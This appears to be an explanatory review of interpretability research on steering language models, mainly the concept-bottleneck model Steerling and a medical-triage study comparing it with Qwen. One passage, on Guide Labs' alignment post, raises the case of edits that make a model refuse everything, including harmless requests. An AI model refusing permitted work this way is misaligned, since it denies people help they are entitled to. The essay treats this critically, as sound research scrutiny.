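A smaller experiment separates the effect of these phases from the rest of mid-training by comparing two copies of the model trained on the same 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, one with the steering phases and one without. The phases raised the average quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. The copy trained with the phases also activated the target concept after its direction was added once.

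These results show that adding a concept's direction can change what Steerling writes about. But after mid-training, steering was still no better overall than describing the concept in a prompt to the pretrained model. The researchers didn't test the same edits on an ordinary network using directions found by probes, so it isn't clear how much the built-in directions help.

Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to weaken that concept makes publishing words less likely, but it also promotes unrelated words on the opposite side of the direction, such as "breakpoints". Removing red from the colour network damaged cyan for a similar reason. Steerling's suppression method therefore lowers the scores of words the concept makes more likely and leaves other words' scores unchanged. The steering scores cover only attempts to strengthen a concept, so they don't measure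 how well suppression works.

### Other ways to design concepts in

Sun and colleagues (2025) had built concept bottleneck language models before Steerling, but with much narrower concept lists. According to Madsen and colleagues, Sun's team used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets of reviews and news, including world, sport, business and technology for the news dataset AGNews. Such a list can suit a news classifier, but a general language model also has to write about subjects such as chemistry and cookery. Steerling's much longer list covers more of this range, and the model's unknown features and remainder carry what the list leaves out.

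Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) build features into a model without choosing their meanings or naming them in advance. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, they put a bottleneck before the MLP in every layer. Each bottleneck passes on only a few active features, whose directions come from a fixed formula. The MLP therefore has to compute with these features, whereas Steerling's single module comes after all the transformer layers. They estimate that their 1.3-billion-parameter model costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model with similar performance.

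In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a design choice, like tokenization. They would decide where the concepts come from and whether to introduce them in the training objective, the architecture or text generation. Shani warns that adding a concept to the architecture doesn't show that the model represents it, because the model may have learned only something correlated with it. One possible test is to retrain a model from different random starting points and check whether the same representations return. Steerling's concept names would return automatically because the developers fixed the list, so the test would have to compare what each concept's activation responds to and how editing that activation changes the text.

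## Missed medical emergencies: monitoring and steering put to the test

Guide Labs tested steering by checking whether Steerling-8B would write about a chosen concept. Correcting a wrong decision is harder, because the edit has to change the wrong answers without changing the right ones. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical messages, some of which described an emergency or another hazard. It compared Steerling, which has a module of named concepts before its output layer, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model without such a module.

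### 400 cases and a list of phrases

One physician wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of which contained a hazard. These hazards fell into 18 categories, ranging from anaphylaxis to privacy concerns. The other 200 cases were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case.

Both models received the same instruction to assess whether a message contained a hazard that required action and to recommend what to do. A program then searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as caught if it found one. By this count, Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling caught 51 (35%).

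The list of phrases was too narrow and missed, for example, answers that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined list, Qwen caught 105 hazards (73%) and Steerling caught 62 (43%), so about half of Qwen's 79 apparent misses were answers that recommended action. Basu and colleagues still used the original list for their main steering results.

### What a probe could detect in Qwen

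To test monitoring, the researchers averaged Qwen's hidden states over all the tokens in each case and fitted a linear probe at each of the model's 28 layers. They trained each probe on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every case. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982, so it ranked a random hazardous case above a random benign one about 98% of the time.

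Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards that Qwen caught. The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, so even if all 15 mistakes were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap is therefore at least 44 points with the original phrase list and about 17 with the refined one. The probe was also trained on 320 labelled cases at a time, whereas Qwen had only a short instruction.

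The probe could have done fairly well just by detecting where a case came from, because most of the hazards were in the physician's cases and most of the benign cases were real messages. A classifier that gave every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0 would rank a random hazard above a random benign case with probability 132/144 × 188/256 = 0.67. Another 30% of pairs would be tied, and ties count as half, so its AUROC would be about 0.83.

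Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's performance within each set, but the overall result limits how poor it could be. The probe wrongly ranked about 680 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazardous and a benign case. Even if all these mistakes were among the 8,976 pairs within the physician's cases, the AUROC there would be about 0.92, so recognising the source can't explain the whole result. If they were all among the 2,256 pairs within the real messages, the AUROC there would be about 0.70. The study therefore doesn't show that the probe would work well on the messages a clinic receives.

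It is also unclear how much of the signal came from Qwen's own processing. The probe at layer 0, where the model has done little processing of the text, already had an AUROC of 0.964. Much of the information may be in the words themselves, since a message that mentions a swollen throat is more likely to be hazardous than one about an appointment. A classifier based on word frequencies would have tested this, but the researchers don't report one.

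Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person for review. The monitor could work even if Qwen itself doesn't use the probe's direction, but the number of false alarms would matter. At the rate of hazards in the real messages, 60 of every 1,000 would be hazardous. A monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign messages would raise 54 correct alarms and 47 false ones. That could be a reasonable workload for a clinic, but it can't be calculated from the AUROC alone.

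### Corrections and damage

The researchers then tried to make the models catch the hazards they had missed. In Steerling, they replaced the activations of 20 concepts associated with each hazard. In Qwen, they computed a direction from the hidden states at layer 23:

direction = average for caught hazards − average for missed hazards

They rescaled this direction to length 1, multiplied it by a strength and added it to the hidden state at the last token. The table shows how many missed hazards each edit corrected and how many correct detections it spoiled. The Steerling results cover only the physician's cases.

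| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high natural values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, learned direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
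| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen, learned direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

In Steerling, editing hazard concepts was no better than editing random ones. Editing the hazard concepts produced 17 corrections but left the model catching fewer hazards than before. Reporting only the corrections would have made the method look modestly useful.

The result for random concepts is also a reason to be cautious about the experiment. The average activation of a concept was about 0.0001, so setting random concepts to 0 should change almost nothing. Yet 55 of the 132 results changed, probably because Steerling's answers varied from run to run. The researchers generated the baseline answers at a temperature of 1, so the model chose words partly at random. They describe switching to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, only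 for two of the Qwen experiments.

The numbers fit this explanation well. Steerling caught 36% of the hazards in the physician's cases. If it answered every case again with the same 36% chance of catching each hazard, it would appear to correct about 30 of the 85 misses and spoil about 30 of the 47 detections. The random edit corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Running the unedited model again with a different random seed would have shown how many changes to expect without any edit.

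### Why the Qwen result is better but incomplete

Steering Qwen along the learned direction raised hazards caught from 65 to 80. At strength 5, it caught 10 more hazards than without steering, while a random direction caught 6 fewer, which is evidence that the direction matters. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10, so the best result has no matching control.

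They also don't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases. The edit pushed every case in the same direction, whether or not the case contained a hazard. An edit that made Qwen recommend an ambulance for everyone would correct all 79 misses and spoil none of the 65 detections, but it would be useless for triage. So the low number of spoiled detections doesn't show that the edit was selective.

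The learned direction may also partly reflect phrasing, because in about half of the "missed" hazards used to compute it, Qwen had recommended action in words that weren't on the original list. Some corrections could therefore be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the narrow list doesn't bias the effects of steering because they applied it both before and after steering, but steering could still have made the listed phrases more common. They also describe computing the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it.

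The steering direction differed from the one that separated hazardous from benign cases (their cosine was 0.50). So the experiment doesn't test whether Qwen's answers depend on the separating direction, and it can't establish that the property is linearly represented, not just linearly decodable.

Another experiment on Qwen used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into thousands of features, few of which should be active at once. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the 20 strongest. This changed none of the 144 results, even at double strength. They think later layers compensated for the edit. This is possible, but adding the learned direction at a single layer did change Qwen's answers, so the feature edit may also have failed for a technical reason.

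### How far this counts against named concepts

Steerling was a poor test subject because it could hardly tell hazardous cases from benign ones. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the benign ones, while Qwen flagged 45% and 16%. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, notes that the released Steerling is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen has been trained to do so, so the comparison mixes the effect of named concepts with differences in training and ability.

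Steerling's weak performance also affected the choice of concepts. The researchers selected those whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards, leaving out the case they were about to edit. If a model catches hazards almost at random, the concepts selected this way will be close to random as well. Their activations differed by only 0.002 on average. The researchers also ignored the sign of the difference, so some of the concepts may have been more active in the missed cases. Setting all 20 to the same value would then push some of them the wrong way.

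Basu and colleagues describe the library as 33,732 medical concepts, but Madsen and colleagues built it as a general library, so it may contain few concepts that correspond to a triage nurse's decision. Its generality also explains the sparsity that Basu and colleagues blame for the failure. They found that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01, but the rest amount to about 27 concepts per case, which is plausible for a short message. Sparsity alone doesn't show that the concepts contribute little to the output.

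The edits may not have worked as intended. The researchers treated the setting as a replacement activation between 0 and 1. According to the manual for an earlier version of Guide Labs' *Steerling* software, a positive value amplifies a concept and a negative one suppresses it, with 2 and −1 given as examples. If the version they used worked the same way, a value of 0 might have had no effect.

The model version is less likely to be the problem. Steerling's steering training took place during mid-training, and Guide Labs says the model it released in February 2026 was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the total after mid-training. Basu and colleagues therefore probably tested a model with steering training, though the matching count doesn't prove it.

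The study is evidence against the idea that named concepts make a model easy to correct, because an outside team tried using the developer's own interface and failed. But it provides little evidence about whether concept labels improve monitoring, because the researchers fitted their hazard probes only to Qwen.

### Guide Labs' own evidence

Guide Labs' own tests come closest to a reply, although they don't address the triage task. Nguyen steered Steerling towards 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. On scales from 0 to 2, the average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783 and writing quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. But changing the topic of a text doesn't show that the edits can improve a decision, which depends on how the facts of a case fit together.

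Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to testing corrections. On prompts asking for harmful content, editing concepts reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. Some edits suppressed concepts active in harmful answers, and others copied the activations of a refusal, "I cannot help with that." The post gives no figures for random edits or for harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so without figures for harmless requests we can't tell how much useful behaviour the edits destroyed.

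### Designing a fairer test

Researchers shouldn't choose concepts only by how well they detect a hazard, because a concept that detects it well may not steer the model well. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored 65,536 features of an image model on interpretability, meaning how well they matched a named concept, and on steering. About 39% were above average for interpretability and 44% for steering. If the two abilities were unrelated, 17% of the features would be above average on both, and the actual figure was 19%. Researchers should therefore use one set of cases to choose concepts and confirm that editing them has the intended effect, then test those concepts on another set.

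One failed steering method doesn't show that a concept can't be steered, either. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards 512 concepts, including about 100 fears. They could steer it towards about 10% or about 75% of the fears, depending on which formatting token at the end of the prompt they took the hidden states from. When they also changed how they computed the directions and which layers they edited, they succeeded with about 95% of all the concepts, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods.

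Random edits are a useful check only if they disturb the model as much as the real edit does. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses random directions of matching size and hides from the judge which edit produced which text. For Steerling, a fair control would change random concepts with similar activations by the same amount as the real edit. Rerunning the unedited model would separate the effect of any disturbance from ordinary variation between answers.

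A triage study should measure the damage from steering by reporting both new false alarms and correct detections that steering spoils. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing every reported repair with a test on similar cases that the model already handles correctly. It also recommends comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after steering, which would expose an edit that only makes Qwen recommend a doctor more often. Finally, it recommends checking the cosine between the steering direction and the output weights for the answer words, because a high value would suggest that the edit promotes those words directly.

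Researchers also need to fix the strength of an edit before the final test. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) finds that the effective range varies substantially between concepts, prompts and methods, which can tempt researchers to try several strengths and report only the best one. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) requires a method to control the output, preserve the model's other abilities and withstand changes to the input, all at a single setting.

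Finally, steering should be compared with simpler ways to correct the same mistakes. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the benchmark *AXBENCH* (2025) showed that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. Basu and colleagues prompted Steerling to watch for signs of urgency, but not Qwen, the model that could follow such a prompt. Fine-tuning Qwen on some of the labelled cases would be another natural comparison, since the probe was trained on those labels too.
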